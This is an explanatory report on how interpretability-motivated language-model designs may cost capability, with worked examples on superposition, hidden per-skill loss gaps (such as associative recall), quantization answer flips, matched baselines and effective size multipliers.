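# What interpretability-motivated design costs a language model, task by task

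## What are interpretability-motivated designs, and why might they cost capability?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers ordinarily train it only for accuracy, so it develops whatever internal workings serve that goal. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that people specify how such models learn but leave open what they learn. Interpretability is the effort to find out what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Most of that effort starts after training, but an interpretability-motivated design is a choice of architecture or training objective that developers make beforehand so that people can understand the resulting model better. Such a choice may make the model worse at some tasks. The design's capability cost is how much worse the model performs than it would have without the constraint.

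### Tokens, loss and nats

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part of the model influences another.

The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of one quarter gives 1.39, and complete certainty gives 0. The unit is the nat. One extra nat on a token means that the right token got about 2.7 times less probability. Average loss is the mean over all N tokens of a text collection that developers kept out of training:

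L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token i | all tokens before i)

This one number is the usual measure of how good a language model is, and so the usual measure of what a design costs.

### Inside a transformer

The transformer, the standard architecture for language models, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward layer. Attention moves information between positions. For example, if a story names Maria in its first line, attention can carry the name forward to the point where the model has to predict it again. The feed-forward layer works on each position separately and computes new numbers from the ones already there. A neuron is one of the numbers in the middle of the feed-forward layer. Its value on a given input is its activation, and an activation function typically sets negative values to zero or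 close to it.

Both parts add their results to the list they started from, and this running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. Its dimensions are scarce relative to the number of neurons that write to it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, but a single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions.

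### Explaining a model afterwards, or building it to be understood

Post-hoc interpretability studies an ordinary language model after it has been trained. A researcher might train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's activations whether a passage is in French. Another might train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates the activations as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. Neither method changes the model, so its capability stays the same.

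In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey of the alternatives, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) object that the explanations these tools produce only approximate the model's computation. A sparse autoencoder, for example, reproduces the activations with some error. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), arguing for their own company's rival approach in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that a probe shows that information is present but not that the model uses it. Researchers can get firmer evidence by changing an internal value and observing how the output changes, but these results are too fine-grained to combine easily into an account of the whole model.

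Designs that constrain the model from the start are meant to close this gap. Gao and colleagues call these designs intrinsic and require that their interpretable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that editing those parts directly changes the output. They accept hybrids in which some information bypasses the interpretable part through a side channel. A developer can use a side channel to recover performance, but the explanation then covers less of what the model does.

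### Four families of designs

The survey sorts designs by five principles: functions simple enough to inspect, units that correspond to human concepts, representations that split into separate parts, explicit modules, and sparsity that emerges in training. For studying capability loss, it is more convenient to sort them into four families by what the developer changes.

- Some designs change the feed-forward layer so that each neuron is more likely to stand for one thing. Picture a dashboard on which one warning light used to cover oil, brakes and doors, rewired so that it covers only oil. SoLU, the activation function that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Softmax Linear Units*, is of this type.
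- Others remove or separate connections. Weight sparsity forces most of a network's weights to be exactly zero, which leaves something like a circuit board with most of its wires cut, where an engineer can follow the remaining ones with a finger.
- A concept bottleneck makes predictions pass through variables with human-readable names. A model that rates restaurant reviews would first have to fill in a form with scores for food, service and price, and the final rating would depend on the form alone.
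- Training rewards can favour readable reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can reward steps that a person can follow, much as a teacher gives marks for showing the working.

The last family, written reasoning, falls outside the survey, which covers architectures and internal computation. It also offers less assurance than the other families because, as Madsen and colleagues point out, the reasoning may be plausible but have no connection to the computation that produced the answer.

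The survey's summary table lists 35 methods and shows how nearly all of them perform relative to an opaque baseline with a single symbol, which is an upward arrow for improved, a wavy equals sign for similar, or a downward arrow for a trade-off. A few rows have a word such as "Moderate" instead. Codebook features, a method that replaces a model's internal states with combinations of entries from a learned list, gets a downward arrow. CB-LLM, a concept bottleneck with a side channel, is marked as similar. Neither entry gives the size of any difference or names a task.

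The table also covers more than interpretability-motivated designs. One upward arrow is for gated linear units, a feed-forward component that developers of ordinary models adopted because it performs well. Gao and colleagues offer the table as a reference and say it is not a comprehensive evaluation. They add that researchers have tested most of these architectures only at small or moderate scale.

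### Why a cost is likely: superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this passage is in French" or "this passage mentions a dog". A network would be fairly easy to interpret if every neuron represented exactly one feature, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One example in Elhage and colleagues' SoLU paper is a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws.

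The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that two features can each be spread across the same two neurons without interfering, so a polysemantic neuron does not by itself prove superposition.

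A small example shows what a layer gains and loses when features share neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must record three rare features, which are whether the passage is about chess, whether it is in Danish, and whether it is about tax law. We can plot the two neurons' values as the axes of a graph, allowing negative values for simplicity. Each feature is an arrow of length 1 from the origin, and the three arrows point as far apart as possible, at 120 degrees. The chess arrow ends at (1, 0), the Danish arrow at (−0.5, 0.87), and the tax law arrow at (−0.5, −0.87).

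The layer stores a passage by adding the arrows of its active features. The next step reads a feature back by measuring how far the stored point lies along that feature's arrow and setting any negative result to zero. Any two arrows overlap by −0.5, so an active feature lowers the reading of each of the others by half a unit, which is called interference. The table compares this shared layer with one in which the first neuron may hold only chess and the second only Danish. Readings are in the order chess, Danish, tax law.

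| Active features | Stored point when sharing | Reading when sharing | Reading with one feature per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Tax law | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Chess and Danish | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

When one feature is active, sharing causes no error, because the interference is negative and the cut at zero removes it. When two are active, the right features come back at half strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel, so no method of reading can distinguish the passage from one with no features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with red, green and blue. A dark red and a medium salmon land on the same point, because the salmon contains all three colours.

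Assigning one feature to each neuron removes the interference and does better in the last two rows. However, it leaves no neuron to represent tax law, so the layer processes every passage about tax law as if the subject were absent.

Which arrangement is better depends on how rare the features are. Suppose each is active independently with probability p, and we score a reading by its summed squared error. The layer with one feature per neuron makes an error of 1 whenever tax law is active, so its average error is p. The sharing layer makes an error of 0.5 when exactly two features are active, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), and an error of 3 when all three are, which has probability p³, so its average error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. If each feature is active once in a hundred passages, the average errors are 0.01 without sharing and about 0.00015 with it, a 66-fold difference. Sharing is better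 until p reaches about 0.46. Shi and colleagues consider the simpler case of two features in one neuron and find an average error of p without sharing and 2p² with it, which are equal when p is one half.

### From the toy to a language model

Tax law lost its place arbitrarily in the example, but in training, which features lost their place would depend on how frequent and important they were. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, the networks represented more of them, despite the interference this caused. The theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which frequent and important features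 tend to get clean directions, while rare or unimportant ones can be packed together with little harm to performance. A rule against sharing should therefore affect rare features first.

Language has many features that rarely occur. For example, Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens. They conclude that removing superposition may be fairly achievable but would greatly reduce the performance of a model with a fixed number of neurons, because a network whose features share neurons probably performs like a considerably larger network whose features don't.

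Sharing lets a network compute more features as well as store more, but the gain in computation is smaller. For one family of yes-or-no tasks, and under assumptions about depth and parameter count, Shi and colleagues report that a network of width m can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features. That is far fewer than the same width can store but, for large m, still far more than m.

The damage may be smaller than this suggests. Training settles at the amount of superposition where a little more or less makes almost no difference to the loss, so the first small reduction should barely increase it. Elhage and colleagues make this argument themselves. They also observe that real models are limited by computation rather than the number of neurons, so one could argue that no capability has to be lost. Madsen and colleagues report only a small, fixed penalty for the concept-based training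 behind their model Steerling-8B. Finally, the researchers who built the toy networks say it is very unclear how much carries over to real ones.

Of the four families, superposition applies most directly to changed feed-forward layers and weight sparsity, which both try to stop features from sharing neurons. A concept bottleneck has a related problem, because it blocks useful information that is missing from its list of concepts unless the design has a side channel. Rewards for readable reasoning don't restrict how features share neurons. If they reduce capability, the reason must be different, perhaps that the clearest way to write down a solution is not always the most effective way to reach it.

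The theory gives reason to expect these designs to reduce capability at a fixed size, but how much they reduce it, and on which tasks, has to be measured. A small average error can fall entirely on one topic. For example, with features active once in a hundred passages, the layer that held one feature per neuron had an average error of only 0.01, all of it on tax law.

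## How can an unchanged average loss hide a large drop on one task?

Average loss gives every token the same weight, so a skill affects it only in proportion to the number of tokens that call on it. To see how much damage can go unnoticed, divide the held-out text into token slices, which are groups of tokens that each call on one skill. One slice might hold all the names that have already appeared in the same document. If slice k contains n_k of the N tokens, its weight is w_k = n_k/N. If the model's mean loss on that slice is L_k, the average loss is

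L = Σ w_k L_k

The weights depend only on the text. When two models read the same text, the difference between their average losses is therefore the weighted sum of the differences on each slice:

ΔL = Σ w_k ΔL_k

Suppose an interpretable model's loss is 1 nat higher than an ordinary model's on 1% of the tokens and the same on the rest. Its average loss is then higher by 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 nats. For a token in that 1%, a loss 1 nat higher means a probability of 0.33 where the ordinary model gives 0.90. If the interpretable model's loss is also 0.0101 nats lower on the other 99% of tokens, the two models have the same average loss, even though the interpretable model is much worse on the 1%.

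Researchers often report perplexity, which hides the drop in the same way because it is e raised to the power of the average loss. An average loss of 2.40 nats gives a perplexity of 11.0, and a loss of 2.41 nats gives 11.1.

### Associative recall in the Zoology study

*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) found this pattern in real language models. Several groups were trying to replace attention because the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. One candidate was the gated convolution, which mixes information between positions using a filter, a learned list of weights for the token one place back, two places back and so on. The filter is the same for every text, whereas attention weights earlier positions according to what the text contains.

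The team trained models of 70 to 360 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection. They compared attention with three gated convolutions (H3, Hyena and RWKV) and one ungated convolution. Attention had the lowest perplexity at every size, but its lead over the next-best architecture shrank from 2.14 points in the smallest models to 0.35 in the largest. A developer who looked only at perplexity might have decided that the remaining difference was too small to matter.

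The researchers then looked at which tokens the difference came from. They suspected tokens that require associative recall, which means repeating a connection that the text has already made. For example, if an article has mentioned Tim Rice, a model that reads "Tim" again should predict "Rice". Nobody had labelled these tokens, so the researchers used a rule. They counted a token as a recall token if it completed a pair of neighbouring tokens that had already occurred in the same text and had occurred at most 1,250 times in the training data. The limit excludes pairs such as "of the", which a model can memorise. The rule picked out 6.4% of tokens. The table gives losses in nats for the second of the three sizes.

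| Model (parameters) | Average loss | Recall tokens (6.4%) | Other tokens (93.6%) | Share of gap due to recall tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (125M) | 2.40 | 0.77 | 2.52 | – |
| Hyena (158M) | 2.45 | 1.61 | 2.51 | 100% |
| RWKV (169M) | 2.45 | 1.74 | 2.51 | 100% |
| H3 (168M) | 2.49 | 1.91 | 2.53 | 88% |
| Convolution without gating (128M) | 2.83 | 3.24 | 2.80 | 40% |

Hyena's average loss was only 0.05 nats worse than attention's. On recall tokens it was 0.84 nats worse, meaning attention gave the right token about 2.3 times as much probability, while on all other tokens Hyena was slightly better. The last column gives each slice's share of the gap, w_k ΔL_k / ΔL. Recall tokens accounted for 82% of the gap on average, but this share varied widely, and the convolution without gating was worse than attention at nearly everything.

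Increasing model size did little to help. A 70-million-parameter attention model predicted recall tokens better than a Hyena model 20 times as large. Adding attention to three layers of a simple gated convolution model with about 360 million parameters closed 85% of the gap on recall tokens, even when the attention was applied only at tokens that had already occurred in the text. Applying it to randomly chosen tokens instead did not close the gap, which is good evidence that the missing skill was recall.

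Earlier tests had not revealed the problem, because gated convolutions solved artificial recall puzzles perfectly. Each text in those puzzles had one question, always in the same place, and the puzzles used fewer than 50 different tokens. Arora and colleagues wrote a harder version with several questions at varying positions and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Small attention models with 64 dimensions solved it at every length up to 512 tokens, while the gated convolutions needed at least as many dimensions as the text had tokens to get above 90% accuracy.

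The study's rule for finding recall tokens is crude, since it misses cases where the text repeats an idea in different words. The models were also tiny by current standards.

### The recall gap since 2023

Newer designs have caught up with attention on average loss but are still behind on recall. Most of them are recurrent, so they read the text in order and keep a memory of fixed size, whereas attention can look back at every earlier token. In *Just read twice*, Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024) tested one such model, Mamba, with 2.8 billion parameters. It matched Transformers in perplexity, but on six tasks that require finding facts in a supplied text it averaged 42.8%, against 47.8% for a Transformer less than half its size trained on a sixth of the tokens. Giving the models the whole prompt twice raised Mamba to 52.6% and the Transformer to 57.8%, so the difference stayed at about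 five points.

Allen-Zhu (2025) made the most careful comparison in *Physics of Language Models*, training 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens each. At 8 billion parameters, every recurrent model had a lower perplexity on Wikipedia articles than a plain Transformer, and a higher average over 13 standard benchmarks. Allen-Zhu then gave each model five sentences stating people's birth years, scattered through unrelated text, and asked for the first person's year.

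With no unrelated text, all the models were right at least 99% of the time. With 500 tokens of it, the Transformers stayed above 99%, while the 8-billion-parameter recurrent models scored 95% to 98% and some smaller ones fell below 75%. With 2,000 tokens, the best of the large recurrent models scored 68.2%, and both large Transformers stayed above 97%. A recurrent design called GDN2 and an improved Transformer come very close to the arithmetic at the start of this section. Their best runs had perplexities of 9.20 and 9.19, yet at 2,000 tokens models of these designs found the year 68.2% and 98.2% of the time.

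The problem did not show up on a popular recall test, in which a model has to retrieve a "special magic number" from one odd sentence hidden in a long text. At 500 tokens every model scored above 99%, presumably because the sentence stands out so much that even a recurrent model retains it.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) repeats the usual explanation that a fixed-size memory cannot hold enough. Allen-Zhu doubts that this applies to the birth-year test, because the memory could hold far more than five names and years, and suggests that recurrent models are slow to learn what to keep. If so, longer training might close the gap.

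Developers have put some attention back. According to *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026), the open-weight model Qwen3.5 uses one attention layer for every three recurrent ones, and Falcon-H1 runs both kinds side by side. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) cites evidence that even a small share of attention layers closes much of the gap on tasks that depend on recall, but some of the gap may remain. In *Retrievit* (2026), hybrids equalled or beat Transformers at finding a sequence of tokens and repeating what followed it, but Transformers remained better at tasks that require giving a position in the text.

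### How a model can lose one skill and keep the rest

Although none of these architectures was designed to be interpretable, they show that a design change can damage one skill and leave others almost untouched, and researchers have some idea why.

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) traced recall to a few attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each move information in their own way. One kind of head condenses each part of the text into a single position, and a head in a later layer picks out the part needed to answer the question. They cut the Transformer Llama-3.1-8B to about half its size, leaving only one head in each of its last two layers, and it still scored 66% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Disabling either of those two heads lowered the MMLU score to about 25%, the level expected from guessing,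 while the average on six tests of knowledge and common sense stayed at 39%.

MMLU requires recall as well as knowledge, because a model has to connect its answer with the right letter, A to D, though researchers usually treat the benchmark as a test of knowledge. The collapse was so complete partly because the pruned model had no other heads that could take over. In the full model, removing the more important of the two heads lowered accuracy from 86% to 62% on a test with 20 pairs of words and numbers.

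An interpretable design might damage a skill in the same way if its constraint falls on the few components that provide it. Weight sparsity could cut connections those components need, and a concept bottleneck could block the information they carry. Under superposition theory, rare features should suffer first, and average loss is least sensitive to them because they belong to slices with small weights. In one direct example from an interpretable model, Steerling-8B's MMLU score fell while its loss held steady. We cannot tell from the recall studies which skill a given interpretable design would lose.

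### When loss does predict benchmark scores

Loss is the standard measure of a language model's training, and within a single run it is usually a good guide to the model's abilities. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, trained versions of the Korean model HyperCLOVA and found that perplexity and task accuracy improved together as each one trained. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes the same pattern in the first stage of training a much newer model.

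In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case that loss also predicts benchmark performance across architectures. Using more than 6,000 saved models, they plotted loss on general text against loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Changing the training data moved the models onto a different curve, but switching from a Transformer to Mamba, changing the model's size or changing the optimizer settings barely moved them. They conclude that two models with the same training data and similar loss will do about equally well on benchmarks, so developers can choose an architecture for efficiency alone. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call this the perplexity-capability correspondence and adopt it as a working assumption.

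This need not contradict the studies of recall, because the two groups of researchers tested different things. The benchmarks in Mayilvahanan and colleagues' study cover common sense and school or exam knowledge, and none requires the model to find a fact in a long passage. Even MMLU didn't require recall from the prompt, because they scored the probability of the answer's text, not its letter. Their results also show some differences on single tasks. A Transformer and a Mamba model that both reached a loss of 2.90 on their training collection had losses of 5.73 and 5.27 on one set of science questions, though most of the other pairs were closer. The study covers only standard training objectives, and they leave open whether someone could design an architecture that fits the data well but behaves differently on tasks, as an interpretable design might.

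When the training data differ, loss is a poor guide to task performance. Shin and colleagues trained one model on posts from community websites and another on a much smaller mixture of five public collections. The first had lower perplexity on the same test text, 171 against 226, but answered only 3% of reading questions exactly right, compared with 30% for the second. Similarly, in the second stage of the NCP-ArchPreview project, three training configurations reached successively lower losses but successively worse benchmark scores, probably because the data for that stage no longer resembled the tasks.

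Changes to the training method can also separate loss from ability, even with the data held fixed:

- *Nexus* (2026) presents a modified optimizer that reaches nearly the same loss as the ordinary one but gives better benchmark results.
- *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in how strongly training pushes their weights towards zero. Lower loss usually went with better results on later tasks, but in three of the five groups of models it sometimes went with worse ones.
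- In an experiment with an artificial language, *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) includes a lookup table that achieved a perfect loss. On one later task, it did worse than every normally trained Transformer in the comparison.

The lookup table is an extreme example of how different internal workings can produce the same predictions. Loss measures only the quality of those predictions on one kind of text.

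### How reliable are downstream scaling laws?

Developers use formulas called downstream scaling laws to try to predict a large model's benchmark scores from the losses of small models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) where scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, got worse, or showed no clear trend.

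The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. When the researchers measured loss on web pages, models trained on one collection seemed to improve faster on a set of conversational questions than models trained on another. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code. Small differences in procedure had large effects, and one common-sense test showed an irregular trend in one laboratory's results but a clean trend in another's.

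Loss may still be informative about the tasks outside the 39%. A score that stays at chance and then jumps may depend on loss in a way that nobody can extrapolate from small models. The two studies disagree partly because accuracy is a rougher measure than the answer losses that Mayilvahanan and colleagues used, since it changes only when one answer becomes more likely than another.

For small interpretable models, benchmarks can also show no difference where one exists. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) reports two 130-million-parameter models whose losses differed by 0.017 nats. Their average scores on seven benchmarks were 41.7% and 42.0%, and which model scored higher varied by task. Models of this size score close to chance on several of those tests. This is a floor effect, in which two models look equal because neither can do the task, so the similar scores don't show whether the models would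 still be equal at a larger size.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

Averaging can also hide changes within a single benchmark. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested several models on seven benchmarks after applying six quantization schemes, which compress a finished model by storing each weight with fewer bits. Accuracy changed by no more than 2%. Yet all but one of the schemes caused many answers, up to 13.6%, to flip from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

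The gains nearly equal the losses because the model is less confident in its wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes them more often. When Llama2-70b answered an MMLU question correctly, its first choice led its second by 0.76 in probability on average, but when it answered wrongly the lead was only 0.43. In one 4-bit version, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. This higher rate nearly makes up for the fact that, on a four-choice test, only one of the three other choices would correct a wrong answer.

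Imagine a test of 1,000 questions on which the original model gets 600 right. At those rates, 30 right answers become wrong and about 53 wrong answers change. If a third of those 53 become right, the model gains 18 correct answers. Accuracy falls by only 1.2 points, although 48 answers have switched between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues report that usually more than a third become right, which brings the two models' scores even closer.

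Perplexity can hide the same thing, because a lower probability on one token cancels a higher one on another. Flips affected 12% to 30% of answers on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school math problems, but only 2% to 4% on trivia questions. Compressed models with many flips also wrote noticeably worse replies in conversation.

More recent work finds the same effect elsewhere. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) compressed a model that answers questions about images, and 265 of 9,000 answers flipped with almost no change in accuracy. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites a study of 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models.

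Flips suggest a lost skill when they run mostly from right to wrong on questions of one type. If they are scattered at random over a benchmark, the model has only switched between nearly tied answers and hasn't lost any particular skill. Some flips also occur by accident, so *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) includes reruns of an uncompressed model with different batch sizes to count them. Accidental flips are a greater problem for interpretable models. A compressed model starts as a copy of its original, but most interpretable models are trained from scratch, and two ordinary models that start from different random weights would also disagree on many questions. A researcher would need to know how many before attributing flips to the design.

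### When average loss is a fair proxy

If no slice improves, the weighted sum implies that the loss on a slice with weight w_k can rise by at most ΔL/w_k, where ΔL is the increase in average loss. If the average rises by 0.01 nats, the loss can rise by at most 0.05 nats on a skill needed for 20% of tokens, 1 nat on one needed for 1%, and 10 nats on one needed for 0.1%. If other slices improve, as they did for Hyena, these limits no longer hold.

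Average loss is a fair proxy for broad abilities when models differ only in size or length of training. A model with much higher loss on the same text is also very likely to be worse at many things. But average loss is a poor proxy for skills needed to predict only a few tokens. It is also a poor proxy for ability when models were trained on different data or when a design changes how a model stores or moves information.

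If an interpretable model matches an ordinary one in average loss, it performs nearly as well on most text, but its developer still has to test individual skills.

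## How should the cost on a single task be measured?

To measure how much a design lowers performance on one task, researchers compare the interpretable model with a matched baseline, an ordinary model that is as similar as possible but lacks the constraint. The two can't match in every other respect because the constraint itself changes the model's size or how much computation it does, so researchers have to choose what to hold equal. For example, a concept bottleneck adds parameters, weight sparsity removes them, and a model with readable reasoning may write longer answers.

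### What to hold equal

| Held equal | Question the comparison answers | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | What does the constraint cost a model of this size? | Some designs reuse weights or set most of them to zero |
| Training data | How much does each model learn from the same text? | One model may need more computation per token |
| Training compute | How much capability does a developer give up on a fixed budget? | A count of operations may not match time on real chips |
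| Inference cost | What do users get for the same cost per answer? | Cost depends on hardware and on answer length |
| Average loss | Does the constraint move ability from one task to another? | The interpretable model usually has to be larger |

*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) shows that the choice of measure can reverse a ranking of ordinary architectures. The Universal Transformer applies one set of weights repeatedly, so it does well for its number of parameters but poorly for the number of operations it performs. The Switch Transformer has many parameters but uses only some of them on each token, so it does poorly for its parameters and well for its operations. Weight-sparse models raise a similar difficulty, because on most chips skipping multiplications by zero saves far less time than the number of skipped operations would suggest.

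For readable reasoning, inference compute matters most. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares models trained to reason in writing with models trained to answer directly. The reasoning models did better at equal parameter counts, but at equal training compute, none trained on general-purpose data matched the accuracy of a direct model. The reasoning models' outputs were also 7 to 15 times longer than those of direct models of the same size. If readable reasoning is longer than ordinary reasoning, some of its accuracy may come from the extra computation, and a comparison that ignores length will understate the accuracy lost by making reasoning readable.

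Comparing models trained with the same compute shows how much performance a design loses, and comparing models with the same average loss shows whether the design affects some tasks more than others. If two models have the same average loss and one is much worse at recall, general weakness can't explain the gap. However, an interpretable model usually needs more parameters or more training to reach the same loss, and either can affect task performance even when loss is equal. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* reports that larger models did better on downstream tasks than smaller ones with equal loss. The model's shape also matters. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a shallow, wide model had a clearly lower training loss than a deep, narrow one but did slightly worse on downstream tasks, although both were trained on the same 250 billion tokens.

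A researcher can reduce these problems by keeping the models' proportions similar and matching the loss twice, once with a larger interpretable model and once with a smaller ordinary one. Stopping the ordinary model early is worse, because developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training and a model stopped before then is unfinished.

The Steerling project includes both a matched and an unmatched comparison. For the matched one, Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of language model with and without their concept module, across the same range of compute budgets, which isolates the module's effect fairly well. For the unmatched one, they compared the finished Steerling-8B with open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. This shows how competitive Steerling-8B is, but it can't isolate the module's effect because the models also differ in data and training method.

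### The effective size multiplier

A loss difference of 0.05 nats is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers convert it into model size. The effective size multiplier is the size of the ordinary model that reaches the same loss, divided by the size of the interpretable model. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, a 1-billion-parameter SoLU model that matches a 2-billion-parameter baseline has a multiplier of 2. A multiplier below 1 means that the interpretable model performs worse than an ordinary model of the same size.

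Ordinary models rarely land on exactly the right loss, so the researcher has to interpolate. Suppose ordinary models with 500 million and 1 billion parameters have losses of 2.80 and 2.65, and an interpretable model with 1 billion has a loss of 2.70. That loss lies two thirds of the way from 2.80 to 2.65. Loss falls roughly evenly with each doubling of size over a short range, so the equivalent ordinary model is two thirds of a doubling above 500 million:

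500 million × 2^(2/3) ≈ 794 million

The multiplier is 794/1,000, or about 0.79.

Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. Developers who want the lowest loss for a given amount of compute use about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the interpretable model, with 1 billion parameters, would train on 20 billion tokens, and the equivalent ordinary model, with 0.794 billion, would train on 15.9 billion. The ratio of their compute is (1 × 20)/(0.794 × 15.9), or about 1.59. In general it is 1/m², where m is the multiplier (here 0.794), so a model that is effectively 21% smaller needs 59% more compute for the same loss. If both models train on the same number of tokens, the ratio is only 1/m, or 1.26.

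Authors have to say which parameters they count. In *Compression Scaling Laws* (2025), Frantar, Evci and colleagues measured the multiplier for ordinary language models with half their weights set to zero. It was 0.87 when they counted every weight and 1.74 when they counted only the non-zero ones. *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* (2023) uses the second convention, under which even a design that hurts performance can have a multiplier above 1. Authors also have to define the equivalent measure for training speed. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out that "1.4 times faster" could refer to tokens, steps, operations or seconds, and to any of several targets.

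Frantar and colleagues found that their multipliers barely changed when they doubled the training data. If the same were true of interpretable designs, a few runs with little compute would be enough to estimate the cost, but researchers should check this at several sizes.

Small differences can also be noise. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the losses of five 300-million-parameter models that differed only in random seed had a standard deviation of about 0.008 nats. The difference in loss between two such models would have a standard deviation of about 0.012 nats, which corresponds to a change of about 5% in size on the curve in the example. These models were trained on only 200 million tokens, so the figure for a normal training run may differ. Still, a multiplier of 0.95 from one pair of models is weak evidence of a cost.

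Researchers can also calculate a multiplier for one task by interpolating the loss on that task's answers or on a subset of tokens. In the Zoology study, Hyena's multiplier for recall was below 0.05, because an attention model one twentieth its size did better on recall tokens.

### Choosing tasks that separate skills

A test is most useful here if a model can fail it for only one reason. The table suggests tests for seven skills.

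| Skill | Possible test | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Rare facts | Trivia questions with no supplied text, such as TriviaQA | Group questions by how often the subject appears in the training data |
| Use of the context | Birth years stated in the prompt | Invent the facts, so the model can't already know them |
| Arithmetic | Short sums with small numbers | Ask for the answer without written steps |
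| Multi-step reasoning | GSM8K, or chains such as "born in the same year as" | Include a one-step version |
| Code | HumanEval or MBPP, which require short programs | HumanEval has only 164 problems |
| Less common languages | MGSM, school mathematics in many languages | Compare each language with English |
| Long texts | The birth-year questions with more unrelated text | Avoid facts that stand out from the text |

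Several of these precautions provide a control. If a model fails a two-step question, it may have failed to find the first fact, and testing it on the one-step version would show this. A low score in Bengali could come from weak mathematics, but a drop in Bengali and not in English suggests that the language is the cause.

*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an ordinary open language model, used 23,000 benchmark scores from 70 models to group tests that ranked the models similarly, then adjusted the groups by hand. The six resulting groups include mathematics, code and science questions. Averaging scores within a group reduces noise, but the method relies on a new model having the same pattern of strengths as the old ones. An interpretable design could change that pattern, so its developers should also report each test separately.

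Artificial tasks make it easier to measure skills separately. Allen-Zhu trained small models on five such tasks, including one that requires following a chain of links and one that measures how many facts a model can store. Recurrent models stored about 40% more than Transformers, but Transformers followed chains two to four times as long. Allen-Zhu first gave every architecture the same component for mixing neighbouring tokens, because some of the recurrent models already had a version of it and the Transformers did not. Differences found on artificial tasks may not appear in ordinary text, although Allen-Zhu reports that several of them did in larger models.

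### Floor effects and prompt format

Floor effects are common in small models. *OPEN-1B* (2026) lists the results of OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary model trained on 4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.5% on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, but only 26.9% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 3.3% on GSM8K. An interpretable model of the same size could lose at most about two points on MMLU before it reached chance. If the two models score equally, the researcher should report that the test couldn't measure a cost rather than that there was none.

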